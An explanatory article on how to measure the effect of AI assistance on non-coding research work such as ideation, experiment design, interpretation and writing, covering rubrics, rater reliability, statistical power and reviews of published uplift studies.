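# How to Measure AI Help with Research Work Other Than Coding

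## Why is AI help with research harder to measure than AI help with coding?

Researchers use AI systems, chiefly large language models, to write code, find ideas, plan experiments, interpret results and draft papers. The value of that help matters to laboratories deciding how to organise their staff, and to governments trying to judge how fast research, including AI research, could speed up. Most attempts to measure it concern coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, and notes that current benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for AI models) mainly cover software engineering and neglect work such as generating and prioritising ideas.

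A programmer fixing a bug usually knows when the job is done, because a test suite (a set of automatic checks on what a program does) fails before the fix and passes after it. An experimenter can give similar bugs to programmers with and without AI and compare how many hours each group takes to pass the tests.

Even AI help with coding is hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and runs trials to measure such help, reported that a growing share of developers would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and that some did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes any measure of time per task less reliable, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Research outside coding has all of these problems and also lacks a test suite.

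### Uplift is a difference between two groups

*Uplift* is the difference that AI access makes to a person's or team's research. A researcher can't do the same piece of work for the first time both with and without AI, so a study splits people into groups, or *arms*, preferably at random, and gives AI to only one arm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define such studies as measuring how much an AI system changes human performance relative to a control group. "Uplift" suggests improvement, but the difference can be zero or negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead.

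Measuring uplift requires comparing a researcher's work with and without AI help. Judging the AI's output alone doesn't make that comparison, and the quality of the output is a poor guide to how much the researcher's work changes. A model may propose an excellent hypothesis that the researcher would soon have reached anyway, or one that she ignores. It may also propose a mediocre hypothesis that leads her to a better idea.

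Studies also need to describe what the group without AI could use. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies and heard about control groups that had access to basic internet search, other software, or human experts. The same AI system would probably look more useful if the control group had a search engine than if it could consult a specialist.

Studies of AI in research make three comparisons that are easy to confuse, and their results can differ a lot. In a hypothetical example, specialists score research proposals from 1 to 5. Researchers working alone average 3.0, researchers with an AI system average 3.6, pairs of researchers average 3.6, and the AI system alone averages 3.4.

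Comparing AI alone with humans gives the AI a lead of 0.4 points. This comparison is relevant to whether an AI system could replace a person at the job. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) uses this design, with a human panel and a set of AI reviewers scoring AI-written and human-written proposals for the same eight projects.

In the invented numbers, humans with AI score 0.6 points higher than humans alone, and this difference is the uplift. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a continually updated pooled analysis of experiments on people working with AI, calls it "augmentation". The paper distinguishes it from "synergy", which is how much the combination outscores the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Synergy is only 0.2 points here because the AI alone already scores 3.4. A study without an AI-only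 arm cannot show whether the human added anything.

If AI helps people as much as a human colleague does, comparing people who work with AI to people who work with a human partner shows a difference of zero. Anyone who took that difference for uplift would wrongly conclude that the AI was useless. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison for research proposals, with some student teams working with AI and others made up only of people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) uses it outside research, randomly pairing each participant with a person or an AI agent to produce advertisements.

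Even after choosing the right arms, researchers must still decide what to compare between them, and time and value can give different answers. METR's note on task substitution (2026) gives the example of a software engineer's eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request (a proposed change to a program) each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests in the same day. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures, provided the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task and divides the day to get the most value. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41%.

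Nobody can write down that value formula for research. METR adds that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks, and research is even harder to divide. For example, reading three papers and then dropping a hypothesis could count as one task or four.

### Four kinds of work with no finishing line

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, sorts AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which found that O*NET, a widely used catalogue of occupations, describes tasks far too broadly for tracking research. Building and running mostly involve code and computing. The other phases correspond roughly to ideation, experiment design, interpretation and writing, which most scientists would recognise.

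Ideation produces candidate questions and hypotheses, sometimes developed into a short proposal. A researcher can always look for one more idea, and stops when a deadline arrives or something seems good enough. AI changes when researchers stop because it can produce another twenty ideas in a minute. The closest thing to testing an idea is carrying it out, which is slow. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experienced researchers carried out ideas from people and from a language model, spending an average of 112.6 hours on each human idea and 93.7 on each AI idea. Expert reviewers still had to judge the results. A good idea may also fail because it was poorly executed.

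Experiment design produces a plan for what to vary, what to measure, which groups to compare and how many observations to collect. Researchers can always add another control condition or run another pilot, so the plan is ready when somebody decides to spend money on it. Software tests are little help in judging the plan, because the code can run without errors even when the experiment cannot answer the question, for instance because all the treated patients come from one hospital and all the untreated patients from another.

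Interpreting results produces a claim about what they mean, usually with a statement of confidence and a view on what to do next. The analyst can always try another model or consider another explanation, and stops when they judge that more checking would not change the conclusion. There is no answer key, because the researchers ran the experiment to find out something they did not know. Study designers can create one by planting a known answer in artificial data, but that can remove some of the open-endedness and need for sensible judgement that distinguish interpretation from calculation. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR concedes that requiring automatic scoring tends to have this effect on tasks.

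Writing leaves the most tangible output, such as a paper, an abstract or a grant application. Submission doesn't show that the work is finished, because the authors choose when to submit and reviewers may well ask for another version. Software can check the spelling, the word count and whether the references exist, but it cannot settle whether the argument holds or the emphasis is fair. The same difficulty affects Chan and colleagues' suggestion that companies track defects in AI-produced work. A defect in code is fairly easy to define, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects are discovered only long after publication.

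### What studies measure instead

For research other than coding, expert ratings, counts of work done, and time to a decision take the place of test suites and task timing. AI graders and self-reports are common substitutes when specialists' time or a proper comparison is too expensive.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating: specialists score the work | Qualities that no program can check, such as whether an idea is new and worth pursuing | How the work would turn out in practice; specialists also disagree with one another |
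| Counts, or throughput: experiments or papers per researcher in a period | The volume of work | Whether any of it was worth doing |
| Time to a decision: from posing a question to a recorded choice to pursue, change or drop it | How quickly a team moves on | Whether the choice was right |
| AI grader: a language model scores the work | Large numbers of outputs, on the same instructions, at little cost | Whether specialists in the field would agree |
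| Self-report: researchers estimate their own gain | Work that leaves no record, such as thinking a problem through | Errors in the estimate, which has no second arm to correct it |

According to OpenAI, counting code and experiments takes fairly little effort, but it is unclear how closely those counts track progress in research. The number of experiments can rise because AI made each one quicker to set up, or because the company bought more computers.

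Self-reports depend heavily on the wording of the question. METR's survey of AI users (2026) asks about speed and value separately. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, and value is what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Someone who uses AI to produce charts that nobody needed can truthfully report a large gain in speed. Chan and colleagues add that novelty may inflate people's estimates at first, and that people may give lower estimates later as they get used to the tools and expect more of them.

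### An example: forty one-page proposals

Suppose forty researchers each write a one-page proposal on the same question, and twenty of them, chosen at random, are given an AI system. Specialists score every proposal from 1 to 5. The AI arm averages 3.6 and the other arm 3.0. The *outcome measure* is the quantity a study records to compare its arms. Here it is the average expert score, and the uplift on that measure is 0.6 points.

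Teams working with and without AI are hard to compare unless they answer the same research questions. Chen and colleagues collected 70 one-page proposals from 35 student teams on 20 questions, but only one question drew proposals from both kinds of team. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from the questions rather than the AI.

Holding the question fixed still leaves open what the 0.6 points measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its users want it to capture, in this case the quality of the proposed research rather than the polish of the writing. The concept comes from psychological testing, where, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, it was used for attributes that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. The quality of an untried research idea is similarly hard to verify directly.

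*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes two main threats to construct validity from the testing theorist Samuel Messick, and both apply to the forty proposals. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend on something other than the attribute of interest. Language models write fluently, so if raters reward fluent pages, the AI arm scores higher even when its ideas are no better. *Construct under-representation* means that the measure leaves out part of the attribute. A single page has little room for sample sizes or fallback plans, so an experiment that could never work may score as well as one that would.

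A *rubric*, a written guide to the dimensions to rate and the meaning of each score, gives some protection. Chen and colleagues ask for separate scores on novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, broad applicability, and correctness and soundness, plus an overall score. An analyst can then see whether an advantage lies in clarity alone. But a rater who enjoys the prose may still mark up soundness too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that both arms need the same criteria, registered before data collection, so that nobody can redefine quality after seeing which arm did well.

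The raters' opinions of AI could also shift the scores. *Blinding* keeps raters, participants or analysts from knowing which arm a piece of work came from. Organisers can blind raters by removing names and file data from the proposals and shuffling them. They can blind analysts by labelling the arms A and B until the calculations are finished.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that participants are harder to blind, because people know whether they are using a chatbot. Those with AI may try harder because they think they are expected to do well, and those without it may get discouraged or work harder to keep up. *Collaborating with AI Agents* partly avoided this problem by giving every participant a partner in a shared online workspace and revealing only at the end whether the partner was a person. Studies that compare AI users with researchers working alone can't hide the AI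 in this way.

Blinding the raters keeps their prejudices about AI out of the scores, as long as they can't guess from the text who used it. It doesn't fix problems with construct validity, because blinded raters can still prefer the more smoothly written page.

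## How reliable are expert ratings of research quality?

Two specialists can score the same proposal with the same rubric, without knowing who wrote it, and still disagree. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different raters give the same work the same score. It is usually low for research, which makes a real effect of AI harder to detect. Study designers can improve reliability, starting with how they ask for scores.

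### From a proposal to a number

A rubric begins with dimensions such as novelty, feasibility, soundness, clarity and impact. Each one needs a question that a rater can answer from the proposal. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had researchers compare pairs of AI-written proposals in computer science. It asked them which experimental design was more realistic given existing hardware and data, to judge feasibility, and which idea they would rather spend time and resources developing, to judge overall quality.

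Scores also need *anchors*, which describe what each point on the scale means. Without them, one rater's 3 may be another's 4. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a four-point scale for originality, where 4 meant a rare idea that was also ingenious, imaginative or surprising, and 1 meant a common or boring one. Every point came with sample ideas. The original samples were about restaurants and tourism, so the team had a language model write scientific ones. A particle accelerator the size of the solar system was one sample of an idea that nobody could implement. Few real proposals will be that easy to score, so it helps to test the anchors on a handful of them first.

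The descriptions that anchor a rating scale can also be ambiguous. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, give the example of the US National Institutes of Health scale, where a 5 for overall impact has two meanings. It can mean that a project promises a highly important contribution but has weaknesses, or that it promises a moderately important one and has few or no weaknesses. Two reviewers who both give a 5 may therefore disagree about both the project's importance and its weaknesses.

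The last step is to produce an overall score. Averaging the dimensions is simple, but high scores on some can hide a fatal flaw in another. A proposal with 5 for novelty, 1 for feasibility, 3 for soundness, 5 for clarity and 4 for impact averages a respectable 3.6, even if nobody could carry it out. Asking raters for a separate overall judgement avoids this, but doesn't show how they weighted each dimension. Zhang and colleagues estimated those weights by checking how well each dimension predicted the overall score. Clarity counted for slightly more than originality, which is a concern because language models write fluently and this could raise their overall scores.

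### When to rank instead of score

Raters can also put a batch of proposals in order, or pick the better of two. A harsh rater and a lenient one may give very different scores but agree on the order. Ranking also separates proposals that would get the same score on a coarse scale. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review*, note that review scores produce many ties, and that some conferences now ask reviewers for a ranking as well.

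*Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 3,156 applications to Canada's health research funder. Reviewers scored the applications assigned to them, then adjusted the resulting order. They agreed more on ranks than on scores, especially when judging the proposed research (0.38 against 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement) rather than the applicant (0.59 against 0.54). At least three-quarters of reviewers had tied scores to break. Because the ranks started from the same reviewers' scores, the study did not test ranking on its own.

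Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the methods separately in seven experiments with online workers. Some workers gave numerical answers and others picked the larger of two. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. The task most like judging research was rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, where the error rate was 29% with comparisons and 31% with numbers. The study is therefore weak support for expecting comparisons to be much more accurate than scores for research proposals.

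Ranking works best when each rater can read several proposals on the same question and when most of the scores would otherwise bunch together. It cannot show whether any of the proposals are good. The usual model for pairwise choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives each work a strength *s* and sets the probability that work *i* beats work *j* at

1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding ten to every strength leaves them unchanged. A comparison between two poor proposals can therefore look just like one between two excellent ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues let raters answer "Both Bad" for this reason.

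A ranking can also hide how close two works are. In an invented example from Gallo and colleagues, sixteen judges all rank one proposal above another but give the two the same average score, so the ranking alone would not show that they are nearly equal. To solve this, Gallo and colleagues have reviewers score first and then rank, and combine both in one model. An uplift study can do the same, using the scores to estimate how much better the AI arm's work is and the ranks to break ties.

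### Measuring agreement

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and an ICC of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed about 6,000 reviewer scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose programme they chaired that year. They split the variance in scores into three parts: 1.28 from the opinion that all reviewers of a paper share, 0.24 from how harsh or lenient each reviewer is in general, and 1.27 from each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the shared part divided by the total, or 1.28 / 2.79 = 0.46. Correcting for harshness removes the 0.24 and raises the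 ICC to 0.50, which means that half of the remaining variation still comes from reviewers' particular opinions.

Averaging over several raters cancels out some of that opinion. If a single score contains a shared part of size ICC and noise of size 1 − ICC, the mean of *k* independent raters keeps the whole shared part but only 1/*k* of the noise. Its reliability is therefore

R_k = k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC),

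which is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. With an ICC of 0.3, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, and the mean of five has 0.68.

A study needs to state whether its reliability figure describes one rater or the average of a panel. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.888 for a panel's averaged scores. It also reports the panel's Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far individual raters agree beyond chance, as 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the dimension. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) uses guidelines that rate an ICC of 0.75 or more as excellent and one below 0.40 as poor. An alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. The panel's ICC is therefore excellent but its alpha is too low on every dimension, so either figure alone would mislead a reader.

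The ICC also depends on how much the works differ in quality. If twenty similar researchers all answer the same question, their proposals may be about equally good, and the ICC will then be low even if the raters are just as careful.

### How much do experts disagree?

The best-known evidence comes from a repeat of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They duplicated a random 10% of the papers submitted in 2021 and sent the two copies of each to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. They analyzed 882 papers.

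The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. The 23.0% may understate the disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the figure is 26.6%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%).

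The two committees disagreed most about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Many of the split decisions were about borderline papers. When committee members looked back at the split decisions, they said in 48% of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

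The scores can also be used to estimate how reliable a single reviewer is. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews. Assuming three reviewers per paper on each committee, applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a single-reviewer ICC of about 0.31. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.29, well below the 0.50 that Cortes and Lawrence obtained by splitting the scores into a part shared by a paper's reviewers and a part specific to each reviewer. The gap may be because reviewers of the same paper discuss it and their scores move closer together, which makes the shared part larger than it would be between separate committees.

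A value near 0.3 is typical elsewhere too:

- Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average of 0.34.
- In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored sets of instructions for medical research agents and reached 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49.
- *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examined expert novelty scores for 98 research ideas on a ten-point scale. Pairs of experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time.

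Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but choose badly. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations seven years later. Low scores did help to identify weaker papers among those it rejected. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, but even if those reviewers had agreed more, they would not necessarily have picked out the influential papers.

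### The same expert, three weeks later

Experts also rate the same idea differently at different times. Zhang and colleagues asked 63 researchers in six departments at Duke University to rate seven ideas on two occasions, typically 23 days apart. Six ideas came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the seventh came from a published paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper appeared both times, and the researchers weren't told to expect a repeat. They scored each idea on eight dimensions and overall, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

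When researchers scored the same idea twice, the intraclass correlation between their first and second overall scores was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). Two different researchers would probably agree less, because they can differ in taste and harshness. A change in one researcher's score had to exceed 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to be clearly more than noise. Researchers were fairly consistent about originality and much less consistent about clarity.

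The paper provides weak evidence of drift, the general shift in standards that its title refers to. The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, but the confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) included zero. The study gives stronger evidence that individual judgements are unstable than that researchers as a group became more generous.

Even a small shift in ratings could distort a study of AI, as the second part of the experiment shows. The team used the first round of ratings to tune the system that picked AI ideas for the second round. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea also gained 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on the unchanged idea leaves a change of −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The tuning may not have helped, but the data are also compatible with a gain larger than 0.29.

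An uplift study can guard against changes in raters' standards by having them score both arms' work in the same period and in mixed order. If rating takes weeks, raters can score a few proposals again later to check whether the scores change.

### How disagreement raises the sample size

A *standardised effect* is the difference in mean score between arms divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If AI raised the true quality of proposals by 0.4 standard deviations, a randomly chosen proposal from the AI arm would be better than one from the other arm about 61% of the time.

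Disagreement between raters increases the standard deviation of the scores without moving the two group averages further apart. A true standardised effect of 0.4 therefore shrinks to an observed effect of 0.4·√R_k, where R_k is the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. With one rater per proposal and an ICC of 0.3, the observed effect is only 0.22.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of detecting an effect when there is none. A study with two equal arms then needs about 15.7 / *d*² proposals per arm, where *d* is the observed standardised effect.

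| Raters per proposal | Reliability of the mean | Observed effect | Proposals needed per arm | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 327 | 654 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 175 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Perfect ratings | 1.00 | 0.40 | 98 | – |

Going from one rater to three nearly halves the number of proposals needed, but going from three to five reduces it by only another 31 per arm. Using one rater per proposal takes the fewest readings, so it suits a study with plenty of existing proposals and few experts. If each proposal takes a researcher several days, it is better to use more raters. Better agreement between raters also helps. If training and clearer anchors raised the ICC from 0.3 to 0.5, a study with three raters would need 131 proposals per arm instead of 175.

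Most studies are far smaller than this. With a true effect of 0.4 and an ICC of 0.3, the forty-proposal example from the previous section, with twenty proposals per arm, would have about a 10% chance of detecting the effect with one rater per proposal and about 15% with three. Perfectly reliable ratings would raise the chance only to about 23%.

Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "no difference" in a study of this size, and much more from the confidence interval. Even if the two averages were exactly equal, the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.6 standard deviations of the observed scores. With one rater and an ICC of 0.3, that corresponds to more than a full standard deviation of true quality in either direction, so AI could have helped a great deal or done serious harm.

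Significant results from such small studies are also misleading. With twenty proposals per arm, the observed gap has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so any study that detects a true effect of 0.4 will overestimate it.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) shows that disagreement between raters can exceed the difference between the systems they rate. The study compared AI agents with and without added instructions for medical research. The two experts' overall scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of agent differed by only 0.39. The estimated ICC was −0.15. Negative values can occur in a small sample when the outputs are similar and the raters disagree. The paper therefore treats its results as exploratory.

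### Many scores from the same raters

Suppose five raters each score all forty proposals. The 200 scores are not independent, because the five scores of each proposal depend on the same proposal. With an ICC of 0.3, a standard test that treats them as independent would give a significant result in about 19% of studies where AI made no difference, instead of the intended 5%.

Averaging the five scores for each proposal solves the problem when every rater reads everything. In larger studies, raters usually read different batches. A harsh rater may then happen to get more of the AI arm's proposals and pull down its average. A *mixed model* deals with both problems by estimating the sources of variation together:

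score = baseline + uplift (AI arm only) + proposal + rater + remaining noise.

The proposal term stops the model from counting repeated scores of the same proposal as new evidence, and the rater term adjusts for how harsh each rater is. The model is the NeurIPS breakdown with an uplift term added. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used a related model, with a term for each manuscript, to study 2,916 reviewers' recommendations on 2,264 manuscripts. The ICC was just 0.17. If researchers submit several proposals each, or answer different research questions, the model also needs terms for researcher and question.

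If one panel scores all of the AI arm's work and another panel scores the rest, any difference between the arms could come from the panels, and a mixed model cannot correct for this. Each rater should therefore read work from both arms.

### Testing every dimension

Testing for a difference on each of a rubric's five dimensions creates five chances of a false positive. If AI had no effect and the dimensions were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. The dimensions usually overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

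The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five dimensions must reach the 1% level. The Holm method is somewhat less strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Zhang and colleagues used it for their eight dimensions, and the smallest p-value rose from 0.083 to 0.37. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of an idea-generating system. The estimates favoured versions that developed ideas over several rounds, but none of the differences in methodological novelty remained significant after correction.

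Correcting for tests on several dimensions requires a larger sample. In the worked example with three raters per proposal, testing at the 1% level raises the number of proposals needed per arm from 175 to about 260. It is often better to name one main outcome in advance, such as the overall score, and treat the separate dimensions as clues about where a difference came from.

Replacing ratings on several dimensions with a single rating may lose little information. In *Ideation Arena*, AI systems' ratings on the five dimensions all correlated with one another above 0.95. The better systems may have been better on every dimension, or raters may have formed one general impression and applied it to all five. When two systems were closely matched, raters chose the longer proposal slightly more often on every dimension, including 56% of the time on overall quality.

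In the same study, 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Yet the order of the systems hardly changed when Chen, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the raters. Each system had taken part in hundreds of comparisons, so much of the individual disagreement averaged out. Averaging does not remove a preference that most raters share, such as one for longer proposals.

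### What a good rubric cannot repair

In *Dr. Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a workspace of the same name, which organises AI agents for research, with general assistants such as ChatGPT and with no AI at all. Seven AI researchers with PhD-level training took part. Blind raters scored the work from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each stage of research. The ideation rubric covered novelty, feasibility, coverage of the literature and clarity of the problem. The experiment rubric covered setup, analysis and interpretation, and the publication rubric covered structure, accuracy, readability and whether the paper gave enough information to reproduce the work. Work done with Dr. Claw received the highest average score at every stage.

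But only the Dr. Claw work was observed. For the other two conditions, participants recalled tasks from the past month and reported their times, switches between tools and opinions of the experience from memory. For Dr. Claw, software logged the times and switches. Blind raters could judge the quality of the work they received, but they could not correct for differences in task difficulty or for the choice of which past work to include. Participants had also practised with Dr. Claw for three weeks but may already have known ChatGPT well, so it is unclear which condition benefited from familiarity.

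Seven participants were also too few for the statistical tests. Of the six comparisons of output quality between Dr. Claw and an alternative, only one was significant at the 5% level after correction (p = 0.0469). That is the lowest p-value possible with seven people and a Holm correction for three comparisons, and it required all seven to score higher with Dr. Claw. If the correction had covered four comparisons, no result could have been significant, however large the benefit. Song and colleagues describe the statistics as exploratory and list the sample size and the reliance on memory among the weaknesses. A stronger study would randomly assign comparable tasks to the three conditions, observe all three in the same way, and recruit many more researchers.

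## Does AI help researchers have better ideas, and do the ratings hold up when the ideas are tried?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) set the pattern for measuring research ideas with expert ratings. In the experiment, 49 researchers wrote ideas, and 79 researchers rated them alongside ideas from an AI system without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty. In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers had people carry out some of the ideas, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

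### A blind contest between AI and experts

The writers worked in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Every idea concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. Such ideas take few resources to test. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factuality or bias, and had ten days to write a proposal. Each earned $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest earned another $1,000.

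The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, it looked up papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers then scored three sets of 49 proposals: the human ideas, the AI ideas that the system ranked highest, and AI ideas that Si picked by hand.

Si and colleagues tried to make the proposals differ only in their ideas. They matched the topics, gave people and the AI the same template, and had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style. Si checked that the rewriting had not changed the human ideas. The AI proposals were still about 30% longer, which may have raised their ratings slightly, since raters in *Ideation Arena* slightly preferred longer proposals.

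| Mean score per idea, 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The lead in novelty is the firmest result. Ideas that the AI itself ranked led by 0.76 points, or about 0.57 standard deviations. The lead was significant whether the analysis counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. Later papers often also describe the AI ideas as less feasible, but that difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

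Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves placed the idea on the same side of the ranking. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where reviewers read finished papers.

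The overall scores also barely correlated with feasibility (0.10), compared with 0.85 for excitement and 0.73 for novelty. A bold proposal could therefore score well even if its experiment was impractical.

The experiment does not measure uplift, because no arm had researchers working with AI. Even in Si's hand-picked set, one person only chose among finished AI ideas. The human ideas were also fairly ordinary by their writers' standards. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea after joining the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system's entries, by contrast, were its best few out of thousands.

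### Researchers with and without AI

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did include an assisted group in *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They compared ideas about common eye diseases from three groups of three: researchers without AI, language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and researchers who drafted ideas themselves and then improved them with a model of their choice. Each member proposed five ideas on a given topic and five after reading a paper. Each group then discussed a topic and produced five ideas together, for a total of 35 per group. Fifteen eye specialists scored the ideas without knowing their source.

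On a ten-point scale, the researchers without AI averaged 5.7, the models alone 5.9, and the assisted researchers 6.7, so the uplift is 1.0 point. The assisted researchers led by 1.7 and 0.8 points on the two individual tasks, but both groups of researchers averaged 6.6 in the group discussion.

The overall gain has a p-value below 0.0001, but only three people produced all the unaided ideas. More ratings make the estimate of those three people's work more precise without showing how other researchers would have done. If one of the three was weak at finding research questions, the AI would look more helpful than it is.

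Chen and colleagues studied 35 student teams and found almost no difference. Each team submitted a proposal and, a week later, a revised version. Human reviewers scored the proposals of teams working with AI 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so this wide interval runs from about 0.6 standard deviations worse to 0.7 better.

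Teams with AI scored higher on soundness (+0.25) and novelty (+0.19), and lower on feasibility (−0.22), breadth of application (−0.16) and clarity (−0.11), but all five intervals include zero. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern for novelty and feasibility, though neither study establishes the loss of feasibility.

Revision had a clearer effect, raising overall scores by 0.18 points (interval 0.07 to 0.30). Teams with AI went from 3.39 to 3.52, and all-human teams from 3.29 to 3.53. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two gains.

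### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the comparison group. The students without AI had human partners, whereas the unaided researchers in the eye study worked alone on the tasks where AI helped. When those researchers could talk to colleagues, the benefit of AI disappeared. Perhaps a language model supplies some of what a colleague does, such as a second opinion, and adds less when a colleague is already there. But the group discussion produced only five ideas with AI and five without, which may be too few to reveal a moderate benefit.

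The assisted researchers in the eye study wrote a draft before turning to the model, so they also got to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that revising helps with or without AI. Unless the unaided researchers also revised, some of the 1.0-point difference may come from revision. In a cleaner design, both groups would revise for the same length of time, but only one would have AI.

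The tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues gave the student teams research questions and left them to work out a method, while the eye researchers had to find the questions themselves. AI could be good at suggesting questions but add little to a plan for answering them, or the reverse, and a single "ideation" score would not show which.

The review process could also have hidden an effect in the student study. Reviewers scored and ranked all proposals on one research question together, and 19 of the 20 questions had proposals from teams in only one arm. If reviewers graded each batch on a curve, giving the best proposal a 4 and the worst a 3, both arms would get similar averages even if one arm's proposals were much better. By contrast, the eye specialists scored ideas from all three groups.

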